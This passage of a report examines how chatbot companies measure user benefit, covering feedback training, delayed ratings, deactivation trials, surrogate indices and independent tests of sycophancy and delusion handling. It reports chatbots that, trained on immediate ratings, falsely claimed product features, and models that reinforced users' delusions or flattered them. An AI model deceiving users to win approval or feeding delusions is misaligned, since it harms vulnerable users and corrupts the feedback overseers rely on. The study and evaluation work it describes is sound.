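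| Model and data | Problem fixed without complaint | Problem fixed with complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

A stronger model then compared pairs of answers, one written with the complaint and one without, where only the first had fixed the problem. On the real complaints, it chose the fixed answer 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. It tended to favor changes in style over corrections, so a company that relied on such a judge could throw away useful feedback.

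The planted errors are stronger evidence than the real complaints, because human checkers agreed only weakly with the AI's verdicts on whether it had dealt with those complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers but didn't train a model on them, so they haven't overturned Liu's training results.

Their experiment shows how much useful information a click leaves out. In a smaller test, Qwen fixed 49% of planted errors unaided, 60% when told only that something was wrong (like a thumbs-down), and 81% when told how to fix it.

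Complaints can still mislead a developer who trains one model for everybody. An AI classifier labeled only 47.9% of the real complaints as applying to all users who asked the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the chatbot should remember that for her, but other users may want meat.

### Learning directly from the next message

A newer method doesn't require anyone to label the feedback. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, let a model look at the user's next message and ask, in effect, what it would have written had it known. For each word (strictly, each token, which can be part of a word), the training signal is

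signal = log P(word, given the chat and the next message) − log P(word, given the chat)

In their example, a user asks for only YES or NO on whether water is wet. The chatbot answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. Suppose the model originally gave the word "water" a 60% chance at that point, but gives it only 10% when the complaint is added to its input. The signal is log(0.1 / 0.6), or about −1.8, so training makes the word less likely. If the user had changed the subject instead, the two probabilities would be nearly equal and training would change the model very little.

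The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations, first a set selected for containing feedback and then a random set:

| Test | Before | Selected chats | Random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
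| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training on the selected conversations improved every score, though most of the gains were small. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on general requests but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. These results suggest that training on ordinary conversations can make a model somewhat more capable, but no real users tried the trained versions.

The method also adapts quickly to one person. A simulated user who liked short, casual answers preferred the trained model's answers more than 85% of the time after only 50 exchanges. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises whatever the user in the conversation wants. That is ideal for someone who wants a plain YES, but if a man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him replies "this makes so much sense" when the chatbot agrees, the method would probably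 make the chatbot more likely to agree. The researchers warn that the method can't tell benign signals from adversarial ones. They suggest giving the model principles for interpreting the user's next message, which might help with both problems.

### Who rates, and what logs leave out

People who rate conversations aren't a random sample of users. Sharma's screening model kept 7.35% of randomly chosen Claude conversations as relevant to disempowerment, but 21.6% of rated ones. The two samples may cover different periods, but the threefold gap suggests rated conversations are much more likely to be personal.

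The mix of raters can also change over time. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have behaved worse, or people may have begun to confide in Claude more. Sharma and colleagues add that as models improve, fewer people click to complain about basic failures, so a larger share of ratings comes from personal conversations. A developer couldn't tell from the trend alone which explanation was right.

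Classifier errors matter most when the thing being counted is rare. Sharma and colleagues checked their grader, Opus, against one person's labels for 50 conversations. It gave the same grade 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. In a separate check, the screening model discarded about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe signs of a problem. False positives could matter just as much. The 0.076% figure represents about 1,140 conversations. If Opus wrongly graded as severe just 1 in 200 of the conversations it read, those errors would account for about 550 of them, and a check on 50 conversations is too small to rule this out. Sharma and colleagues say their rates aren't precise.

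Logs also end when the user closes the chat. OpenAI and MIT could ask people in their trial how lonely they were after a month, but Sharma's team saw each conversation in isolation. A transcript can't show whether a woman who left her husband after Claude called him toxic is relieved or devastated a year later.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because companies hold most of the data. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are public, but Liu and colleagues note that logs for newer models are hard to get. Sharma's team published its grading instructions, so other companies can run the same analysis on their own users. Even inside a company, privacy limits what staff can read. In another study of Claude's use, Anthropic had people check the classifications only on conversations that users had agreed to share, for instance by submitting feedback, so those checks have the same selection problem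 as the ratings.

### How an average hides a rare harm

Suppose 80% of rated conversations with a chatbot get a thumbs-up. A new version seriously harms the user in one conversation in 1,000, and users rate harmful and harmless conversations equally often. With these invented numbers, the company would see the following:

| New version | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| No harm | 80.00% |
| Every harmed user clicks thumbs-down | 79.92% |
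| 90% of harmed users click thumbs-up | 80.01% |
| Every harmed user clicks thumbs-down, but approval among the rest rises to 80.5% | 80.42% |

Even if every harmed user complains, approval falls by only 0.08 points. In an A/B test with 100,000 ratings per version, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.35 points, too large for the company to detect the drop. Reducing the margin to 0.08 points would take about 1.9 million ratings per version, or 1.9 billion messages if one in 1,000 gets a rating. In the last row, the harmful version gets the higher approval rating because its recipes and emails are slightly better. At 100 million conversations a day, it would harm someone 100,000 times a day.

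The company could look at approval separately for each kind of conversation. This would reveal the harm in the second row, where the affected users are angry, if the company already knew which conversations to group together. It would not reveal the harm in the third row, where the affected users are happier than average. Sharma and colleagues found this pattern among Claude users who had adopted false beliefs.

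## Ways to measure whether users benefit

Collecting more thumbs-up clicks won't reveal a harm that users rate highly. To find one, a company can ask users later, ask them a different question, take the product away for a while, or have other people judge the results. Companies could game all of these methods, but some are much harder to game than thumbs-up clicks.

### Ratings after the outcome

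A person who rates advice immediately doesn't yet know how it will turn out, so her rating partly depends on how well she expects it to go. A chatbot can raise its rating by making her too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared chatbots trained on immediate judgements with chatbots trained on judgements made in hindsight.

In the main experiment, a customer needs a feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and either picks one of three products or buys nothing. The chatbot can see the details of all three, but the customer has to ask for them. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and judged which of two conversations was better. In the immediate condition, it judged them right after the decision. In the hindsight condition, it was first shown whether the product had the feature. The team trained two smaller Llama models on about 10,000 of these comparisons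 per task.

Liang and colleagues measured benefit by a fixed rule. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the feature scores −1. For a suitable product,

benefit = price of the cheapest suitable product / price paid

so someone who pays $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scores 0.8. During training on immediate judgements, simulated satisfaction kept rising while benefit fell below zero, because the chatbot learned to claim features that the products didn't have. During training on hindsight, satisfaction and benefit rose together.

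The team then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other:

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots got nearly identical ratings at the end of the chat, even though customers of the first would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. This is good evidence for using delayed ratings when the outcome is a single fact. It is weaker evidence for using them for life advice, because the researchers told participants which feature to look for and revealed the outcome within minutes.

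Simulated outcomes are quicker to collect for training than real ones, and they hurt nobody. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulations don't have to be perfectly accurate, as long as the model that predicts the outcome doesn't see what the chatbot told the customer. A false promise then can't improve the prediction. But it is much harder to predict how a woman will feel a year after leaving her husband than whether a television has 8K resolution.

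A company could also measure real outcomes, such as by asking the tenant two weeks later whether her landlord has fixed the boiler. But it could game the results by asking mostly about subjects where outcomes tend to be good. Delayed ratings also miss whatever users never find out. People who bought nothing in Liang's study got no further information, so a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase could have kept a high rating.

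### Surveys of considered preference

A survey can ask users whether they want more answers like the one they got, rather than whether they liked it. Responding takes more thought than a click. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) took this approach with 806 Twitter users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*.

For each person, the researchers collected the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking put first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. In Twitter's own A/B tests, the engagement ranking had made people spend more time on the site. But users valued the tweets it chose only 0.06 standard deviations more than the recent tweets, and they valued its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than the recent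 political ones.

On Twitter, engagement was a tolerable guide to what people wanted overall but a bad one in politics, where ranking by engagement favoured angry tweets. A chatbot company that surveyed its users would similarly have to look at the results for recipes and relationship advice separately.

Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's tweets by the survey answers. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Selecting posts by what people want on reflection may suit them better than selecting by what they click on, without being any fairer to others. But the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with millions might do better.

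A chatbot company could show users some of their conversations from last month and ask which were worth having. The answers would depend heavily on wording and timing. "Did you enjoy our chat?" asked right after a friendly conversation will get more favorable answers than "Was that a good use of your evening?" asked the next morning. The survey is more trustworthy if the company doesn't train on the answers, because training on them would teach the chatbot to get good survey results, just as it learns to get thumbs-up.

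### Taking the product away

Users can't observe how they would have fared without a product, but researchers can estimate this by randomly choosing some users to stop using it. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These people spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported higher wellbeing. After the experiment, they used Facebook much less than before.

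In longer trials before the 2020 election, researchers compared people who deactivated Facebook or Instagram for six weeks with a control group that deactivated for only the first week. Reason (2025) reports that emotional state improved by about 0.06 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and 0.04 for people who left Instagram, though the Instagram result is not statistically significant after a correction for the number of effects tested. Business Today (2026) describes the gain as about 3.8% more people saying they feel happy "often" instead of "sometimes". An average effect this small would be easy to miss in a trial of a few hundred people.

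Business Today also reports that participants moved to other apps instead of cutting their screen time. Someone who gave up ChatGPT for a month would probably switch to Claude or Gemini, so the trial would measure only ChatGPT's benefit over its nearest rival. Researchers could ask people to give up all chatbots, but METR found that many programmers no longer want to work without AI. A company could also influence the result by choosing whom to recruit, since the people who depend most on a chatbot are the least likely to volunteer.

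### Paying people to give it up

Economists often value a free product by the smallest payment a person would accept to go without it. To remove the incentive to exaggerate, researchers compare the amount a person names with a random offer. Suppose a woman says she would give up her chatbot for a month for $40. If the random offer is $55, she gets $55 and has to stop using it. If the offer is $25, she keeps the chatbot and gets nothing. Exaggerating wouldn't raise the offer, and it could make her miss one she would have been glad to take.

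The result is in dollars, so a bedtime story and a tax answer can be compared on the same scale. The choice is also much more serious than a click, because real money depends on it. But Allcott and colleagues found that people put a lower value on Facebook after four weeks without it. They conclude that the usual measures may overstate consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. People may have overestimated how much they would miss Facebook, or may have lost the habit.

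A company can raise the price users would demand to give up its product by making the product hard to leave. A junior lawyer who can no longer draft a contract without ChatGPT would demand a lot of money to give it up, and so might someone whose chatbot has stored details from three years of her life. Researchers should ask users for their price before and after a period without the product. A large drop suggests that habit accounted for much of the first figure.

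### Results that other people check

Outsiders can check the results of some tasks without asking users how they feel. Researchers could randomly assign job applicants to two chatbots and count the interviews they get, or have students study with a chatbot for a term and then take an exam without one. METR's timed tasks showed the value of such checks, because programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had not. These measures are hard to game if outsiders choose the tasks. A company that chose its own could pick tasks its model does well, or count finished work and ignore mistakes found later.

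When waiting for the outcome would take too long or be dangerous, experts can judge the chatbot's answer instead. For example, a physician knows that a man with chest pain and a numb arm should call an ambulance, even if he dislikes that advice. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical AI, describes HealthBench, a public test that OpenAI developed with 262 physicians from 60 countries. It contains 5,000 health conversations and uses rubrics written by physicians, which list what a good reply should or shouldn't do.

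The average scores of leading models doubled within a year. But worst-case scores were about a third lower than the averages, and the models still didn't reliably handle emergencies or ask for missing information. A patient with one urgent question needs that answer to be good, so the worst-case score deserves at least as much attention as the average.

A rubric measures the quality of advice but not what the patient does with it. A reply with a perfect score doesn't help a patient who finds it so alarming that he closes the app. When a rubric gives credit for each useful point, a model can also game it by mentioning everything, which makes the most important point hard to find.

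### Benchmarks of autonomy and wellbeing

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method. It covers human agency, defined as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in the world. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each of six behaviours. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded the replies of 25 chatbots, starting each reply at ten points and deducting some for each fault.

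| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, above money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the chatbot to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
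| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

To check the grader, the team had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. o3's agreement with the average human grade was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. This supports using o3 as a grader, but it also shows how little people agree about what respecting a user's agency involves.

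In tests by Sturgeon and colleagues, three versions of Claude 3.5 scored between 89% and 94% on maintaining social boundaries, but the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. They suggest that companies may have incentives to stop building models that turn down close relationships with users. They don't establish why the scores fell, but Anthropic could investigate whether user ratings played a part.

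Nobody has shown that people who use a high-scoring chatbot end up with more control over their lives. Each test covers only one message and one reply, and Sturgeon and colleagues call for randomised trials of the behaviours. They also warn developers not to optimise for the scores. A chatbot that ended every reply with a clarifying question would score higher on the first row but annoy its users.

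HumaneBench is a similar test from Building Humane Technology, a public benefit corporation. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* reports that it gives 15 models 800 prompts about matters such as body image and unhealthy attachment. Each model is tested with its ordinary instructions, with instructions to put humane principles first, and with instructions to disregard the user's wellbeing. ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* reports that the models behaved acceptably by default, but 67% turned harmful when told to ignore people's interests. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to behave acceptably.

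The last condition is relevant to businesses that build a manipulative companion on someone else's model. It is less relevant to ChatGPT, since OpenAI presumably doesn't instruct it to harm people. The three judges were language models, and two of them, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were among the four models that held up. Models may prefer answers like their own, so human grades would make this result more convincing.

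Short tests can't detect whether a chatbot slowly becomes someone's only confidant. ImpactBench partly addresses this with 48,540 longer conversations between ten models and simulated adults and teenagers, according to MIT Media Lab's *Whether AI supports mental health or encourages harm?*. Human experts reviewed results. But simulated users have no real friendships that a chatbot could harm, so the benchmark measures only how the chatbot behaves.

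### When an early measure can replace a late one

The most informative measures take months, and companies want to decide within weeks. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, work out when early results can stand in for late ones. Their method uses two groups of people. In the first, an experiment has assigned a treatment but only the early results are in. In the second, researchers know both early and late results but not who got the treatment. They use the second group to estimate

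surrogate index = expected late outcome, given the early results and the person's background

and then compare the average index of treated and untreated people in the experiment. If smaller classes raise maths and reading scores, for example, the index converts those gains into an expected change in high school graduation.

This comparison gives the true long-term effect if three conditions hold. The treatment must be random, or as good as random once researchers adjust for people's backgrounds. The link between early and late results must be the same in both groups. The third condition, surrogacy, is the hardest to meet. It requires the treatment's whole effect to pass through the early results, so that once we know a person's early results and background, also knowing whether she got the treatment doesn't help us predict her late outcome.

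Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and predicted them from the first six quarters of data there and data from three other sites. The predictions came close to the programme's real effect over nine years. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a similar index matched the effects on 18-month revenue using one month of data. The revenue result is encouraging for companies, but it doesn't measure whether users benefited.

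A chatbot could fail the test as follows (the numbers are invented). Suppose each extra point of satisfaction in week one is associated with 0.2 more points of wellbeing three months later. A new version raises satisfaction by 0.5 points, so the index predicts a gain of 0.1 points in wellbeing. But the new version raised satisfaction by flattering people, who then left their quarrels unrepaired. This lowers their wellbeing by 0.3 points, a loss that is not reflected in the satisfaction score. Even if satisfaction does cause wellbeing, the true effect is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 points.

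Meta's correlation between hearts and retention doesn't meet the surrogacy condition either, since enthusiasm for new apps could explain both. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a hidden common cause like this can produce the surrogate paradox, in which engagement rises while retention falls. Even a perfect surrogate for retention wouldn't measure user benefit, which is a different outcome.

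Early results rarely seem to mislead companies about their own goals. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed that effects rarely change direction over time. An analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix found that decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time.

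The exceptions are worrying because several involve the quality of content. When Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar material for some users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When it sent fewer, more relevant notifications, users spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. Flattery in a chatbot may well act like clickbait, increasing use at first and reducing it later.

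Sigerson and colleagues also describe how a company can ruin a good early measure by pursuing it. For example, people who are active on day seven may tend to be active on day 60. A team can raise day-seven activity by sending everyone a notification that day, but that activity then no longer predicts activity on day 60. The experts concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, even for checking whether early measures work.

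### A three-month trial

A chatbot company could run such an experiment on user feedback. It would train two versions of each release with the same text, annotators' comparisons and safety training, but only one would also learn from thumbs, hearts, return visits and other user feedback. The company would have to avoid using A/B results to choose between candidates for the version trained without user feedback, because those results also reflect user feedback. It would then randomly assign each person to one version and measure their wellbeing and task outcomes after three months.

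The company would need to update both versions regularly. If it left the comparison group on an old model, it couldn't tell the effect of user feedback from that of other improvements in training. The trial would therefore test a policy of using feedback, and the effects of that policy could differ from one release to the next. Training two versions of each release is expensive, but they could share the early stages of training.

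The number of people isn't an obstacle. For two equal groups,

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. An effect of 0.1 would move an average user from the 50th percentile of wellbeing to about the 54th, and detecting it takes about 1,570 people per group.

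| Effect | Example of that size | People per group | If a quarter drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Lower satisfaction with social life after three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot | 390 | 520 |
| 0.1 | The target in this design | 1,570 | 2,090 |
| 0.06 | Giving up Facebook for six weeks | 4,360 | 5,810 |
| 0.01 | A harm of 0.5 to one user in 50, and no effect on the rest | 157,000 | 209,000 |

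A company with a billion users could manage even the last row, though it would do better to recruit more people from the groups it worries about. A three-month test isn't unusual either. Sigerson and colleagues count at least seven platforms that have tested a single feature for that long.

Dropout can bias the result as well as shrink the sample. Suppose the two versions are equally good, but 10% of one group drop out, and they are 0.5 standard deviations less happy than their group's average. That group will then look almost 0.06 standard deviations happier than the other, more than half the effect the trial is designed to detect. The researchers should therefore follow everyone they assigned, including people who stop using the chatbot, and pay them for the final survey either way. Luettgau's trial shows that a high response rate is possible after a few weeks, though it is harder to get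 after three months.

Companies often run A/B tests without asking each user, but a trial with questions about loneliness or debt needs explicit consent. People who agree may be more stable than people who don't, and excluding anyone in crisis would leave out the people who could be harmed most. A trial could include vulnerable adults who consent, with clinicians watching for danger and rules set in advance for when to stop. An outside institution should hold the survey answers, since few people will tell a company about their drinking if it also shows them ads.

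The choice of outcomes matters as much as the sample. If a trial measures five unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. A company that chose its outcomes after seeing the results could publish the flattering one. It should publish a short list of outcomes before the trial starts, and users and outside researchers should help write it. Dividing a 5% overall risk equally among five outcomes raises the required sample to about 2,340 people per group, which is still a small number of users for OpenAI or Meta.

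### Is measuring benefit paternalistic?

An adult who enjoys a flattering chatbot might reasonably object to a researcher deciding that he would be better off with a blunter one. This objection has force against standards set by experts. Sturgeon and colleagues mark a chatbot down for agreeing to be someone's girlfriend, but concede that some people would find this appropriate in a product made for companionship. They also accept that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer over a clarifying question. Even relying on a wellbeing survey can be presumptuous, since someone may knowingly choose to spend a miserable year writing a novel.

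Users can set the standard for benefit themselves. Before a trial, each participant could write down what she wants from the chatbot, and after three months say whether she got it and whether she still wants it. If a widower wanted company in the evenings and got it, the trial would count that as a success, even if the researchers would have preferred a different outcome. It would count as a failure, by her own account, if a student wanted to learn Spanish but let the chatbot write all her homework. Measuring benefit this way doesn't force anyone to change, since the company could publish the results and let people choose which version of the chatbot to use.

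Milli's survey shows that asking users what they want is practical, since people could readily say which tweets they wanted more of. It is also less paternalistic than training on hearts, where the company decides what a heart means without asking the user.

Considered judgements have limits too. Months of conversation may change what a person wants, which is the problem Carroll raised, so the trial should record her goals at the start and report any change without treating either set as the true one. Someone with a delusion may sincerely say that the chatbot has helped him. And the sister waiting for an apology isn't a participant, so her judgement isn't recorded. For these cases the trial also needs a few outcomes that don't depend on the user's opinion, such as hospital admissions, which hardly anyone would call it paternalistic to count as harm.

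## Company claims compared with independent tests

Companies mostly publish scores for what their chatbots write in test conversations, and seldom report outcomes such as hospital admissions among users. Outsiders run similar tests, so their results on sycophancy, delusions and suicide can be compared with the companies'.

### What OpenAI claims about ChatGPT

OpenAI says GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI also says that in long simulated conversations about self-harm, newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model, and that clinicians helped shape both the answers and the tests.

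The sycophancy figure comes from the system card, a technical report that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. In a sample of real answers, GPT-5 was sycophantic 69% less often than the last version of GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less often for paying users. OpenAI called these figures preliminary. On a fixed test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 to 0.052, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so it had trained GPT-5 on something close to the test.

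OpenAI updated GPT-5 that October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card sensitive conversations* gives the share of test answers that followed its rules:

| Subject | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health, such as psychosis | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm, user expresses intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, user asks for instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

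The tests in the first two rows didn't exist in August. OpenAI later ran them on the August model, according to the web version, *GPT-5 sensitive conversations*. That model, which OpenAI had launched as much less sycophantic, broke the company's later mental health rules in nearly three-quarters of the test answers. Both results can be accurate, because the August figures describe ordinary conversations while the October tests use difficult ones. OpenAI warns that the October error rates don't represent average use.

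The 99% figure is for single responses, but a person in crisis may send hundreds of messages. If failures were independent, a conversation with 100 responses would have a 63% chance of containing at least one failure. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations that go badly wrong, which are the ones that matter most, so the real chance is lower.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes how mental health experts helped the company teach the model to recognise distress and guide people towards professional care. More than 170 experts took part, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI reported 65% to 80% fewer answers that broke its rules. Outside experts who reviewed more than 1,800 answers found 39% to 52% fewer problematic ones from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The two ranges have different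 baselines, but the experts' range is probably the better guide to how much an ordinary user gained by switching from GPT-4o.

Clinicians had more influence over a later test, which OpenAI presented in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that the test contains 1,215 synthetic conversations. For each one, two specialists independently wrote criteria for a good answer and a third reviewed them. OpenAI also consulted 44 people who had used AI for emotional support, but only about non-acute conversations. It concluded that their views could complement clinical judgement but not replace it. That is sensible for emergencies, but it gives users little say in what counts as help with everyday problems.

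### What outsiders found about ChatGPT

The most detailed outside test supports OpenAI's claim of progress. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a fictional user called Lee, who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The researchers, at the City University of New York and King's College London, gave every model the same earlier conversation, of up to 116 turns, followed by a worrying message, such as Lee proposing to stop his psychiatric medication or asking for help recruiting followers.

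People with psychology training rated the answers from 0 to 3 without knowing which model wrote them. Risk covers behaviour such as accepting the delusion or adding to it, and safety covers behaviour such as challenging it or suggesting outside help.

| Model | Risk | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
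| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |

GPT-4o got worse as the earlier conversation got longer, with its risk score rising from 0.77 to 2.12, while GPT-5.2 got better. When Lee wanted a letter telling his family that the simulation was real, GPT-5.2 refused and instead drafted one in which he admitted he was frightened and needed support. The test used the original GPT-4o from May 2024, which was less flattering than the versions people used in spring 2025, so GPT-5.2's improvement over those may be even larger.

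Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 chatbot versions. It found that newer models respond much better to obvious crises. Digital Trends reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, was less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

But Transluce also found most models too willing to help with farewell notes and fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026). In May, OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* had described training ChatGPT to connect an ordinary-looking request with earlier signs of distress. Transluce's finding concerns this same skill, though it covers most models, not ChatGPT specifically.

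Early evidence on GPT-5 is mixed. Nicholls and colleagues created Lee's conversation by talking to GPT-5 Instant in the ordinary ChatGPT interface in September 2025, a month after OpenAI announced the fall in sycophancy. The chatbot took the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and helped Lee keep a log of evidence for the simulation. The researcher was steering the chatbot towards this behaviour, so the conversation doesn't show how often it would happen. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* describes a similar exercise, in which a psychiatrist and a psychologist posed as patients. When one claimed to be "the next Einstein", GPT-5 went along with it and offered to model related crypto investments.

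GPT-5 was one of the two best models on Spiral-Bench, an independent test in which another AI plays an easily influenced user. The Decoder reported that it scored over 86 points, while the weakest model scored 22.4. The August model did much worse on OpenAI's own later test. The two tests may not have used the same version of GPT-5, but the gap also shows how much a score depends on which conversations the tester chooses.

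### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the model encouraged delusions much less than its predecessors. Nicholls and colleagues didn't test those predecessors, so they couldn't check the size of the improvement, but Opus 4.5 did very well in their study. It typically stopped the conversation, admitted it had helped build the delusion, and urged Lee to contact someone.

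It also made mistakes that a single score would not show. After the full conversation, it tried to stop Lee from recruiting followers, but it argued as if his delusion were true, telling him that "the ledger is real". Its answers were the warmest in the study, and Nicholls and colleagues couldn't tell whether this warmth would make a real user more likely to accept help or more attached to the chatbot.

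Another outside test, mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026), gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the highest overall score in conversations about suicide risk. All the models did worse on eating disorders, where they missed subtle signs of a crisis. Anthropic's own study of its logs is in some ways less favourable to Claude than these outside tests.

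Google's claim is harder to check. Megan Jones Bell, a senior director, told Axios that Gemini "continues to improve" and that the company is committed to Gemini playing a positive role in people's wellbeing, but she gave no measure of either. Gemini 3 Pro was in the riskier group in Nicholls's study. It often accepted Lee's delusion while trying to limit what he did about it, for instance by advising him to keep a "dual awareness" and carry on as normal. But mpathic put Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller model, among the top performers on suicide risk. Recognising a suicidal user and resisting a delusion are different skills, so both results could be right, and Google could truthfully quote only the better one.

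### How an accurate score can mislead

A sycophancy score depends on what the tester counts as sycophancy. Nicholls and colleagues scored praise separately from accepting the user's delusion. They found little praise from any of the models, and none in some of the most damaging answers. A chatbot can therefore praise users less and still accept their delusions.

Soon after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI made it warmer because users found it cold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, the new version said "good question" and "great start" more often, but OpenAI reported that its internal tests showed no increase in flattery. Presumably the tests didn't count those phrases as flattery. That is defensible, since a teacher who says "good question" isn't necessarily flattering the student, but users who dislike the phrase would disagree.

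Some kinds of agreement are also easier to test than others. For TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'*, a journalist tried to get ChatGPT to agree with her. It rejected the claim that people use only 10% of their brains and advised her against quitting a secure job to build an app. But when she asked it to guess her intelligence from one conversation, it rated her "clearly above average" and explained why at length, with some caveats. Five informal questions are weak evidence, but a test of only factual questions would have missed the flattery.

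A weak baseline makes improvement look larger. On mental health, OpenAI's October model broke the rules about 90% less often than the August model, mostly because the August model had done so badly. On self-harm intent, the reduction was only 47%, although the October model scored slightly higher there than on mental health. A simple instruction can also produce a large reduction. Clubic reports that two researchers at Georgia Tech told eight models not to endorse what users said merely to be agreeable. In 1,280 simulated conversations, this cut the confirmation of delusions by 73.8%. The result is encouraging, but the researchers note that they haven't tried the instruction with real patients.

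An average also depends on the mix of questions. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) found that 332 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations concerned mental health. The percentages it reports imply that about 89 of these concerned postpartum depression, 15 a suicidal crisis and three psychosis. A model could fail all three psychosis conversations and its overall score would hardly change. MentalHealthBench is much better in this respect, since 28.3% of its conversations are emergencies, but OpenAI warns that its mix of topics doesn't match real use of ChatGPT either.

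Most of these tests rely on simulated users, and Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Simulations* that nobody knows how closely such test sets match the way real people write. Outside researchers have the same problem. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots' conversations with teenagers, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to play the teenagers. The researchers chose this model after four clinicians compared the realism of candidate models in ten conversations, without knowing which model had written each one. This was a sensible check, but a real teenager may hint at trouble in ways that neither the clinicians nor the model would think of.

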